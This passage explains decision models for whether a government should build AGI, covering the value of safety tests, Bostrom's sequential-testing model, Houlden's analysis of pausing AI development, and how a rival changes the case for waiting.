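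In the mixed case, a government that could learn the true risk before deciding would build AGI unless the risk was 20 per cent. With *D* at −90, this would raise the average payoff from 3.1 to 4.1, so the government should wait for the answer if it would lose less than about a quarter of the benefits by doing so. If tests caught dangerous AGI only half the time, the payoff would be 3.6, and the government should give up no more than about 14 per cent of the benefits by waiting. With *D* at −990, waiting for a conclusive answer is worth only 0.5, which is slightly more than never building but far more than building at once.

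Real tests would give only gradual evidence. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four tests out of five on average. In the mixed case, if AGI proves possible, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is the dangerous kind. Three passes in a row lower that chance only to about 12 per cent, and ten lower it to 3 per cent. A failure on the first test would raise it to 83 per cent. Bostrom therefore recommends launching soon if the tests go well and continuing to work if they don't, instead of setting a fixed date. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

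A pause that brings no new evidence is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer by enough to justify the delay. Houlden considers AI that would add 30 per cent growth at a 1 per cent yearly risk, and a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5 or 10 per cent of its value. In most versions the pause does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It does more good than harm only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either society cares a lot about the future or the pause achieves the larger reduction. But the pause can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.3 per cent, while the losses are around 0.4 per cent. Houlden later found an error in the code for longer pauses, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases where the original did not.

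A rival makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose that a government is sure to finish first if it builds at once, but that if it waits, the rival may overtake it and build AGI without checking whether it is safe. Suppose also that losing to a rival's safe AGI is worth −5, and that losing the lead does no harm if AGI is unreachable. With *D* at −90, waiting until the answer is certain is better than building at once only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 12 per cent. With *D* at −990, waiting is better as long as that chance is below about 73 per cent.
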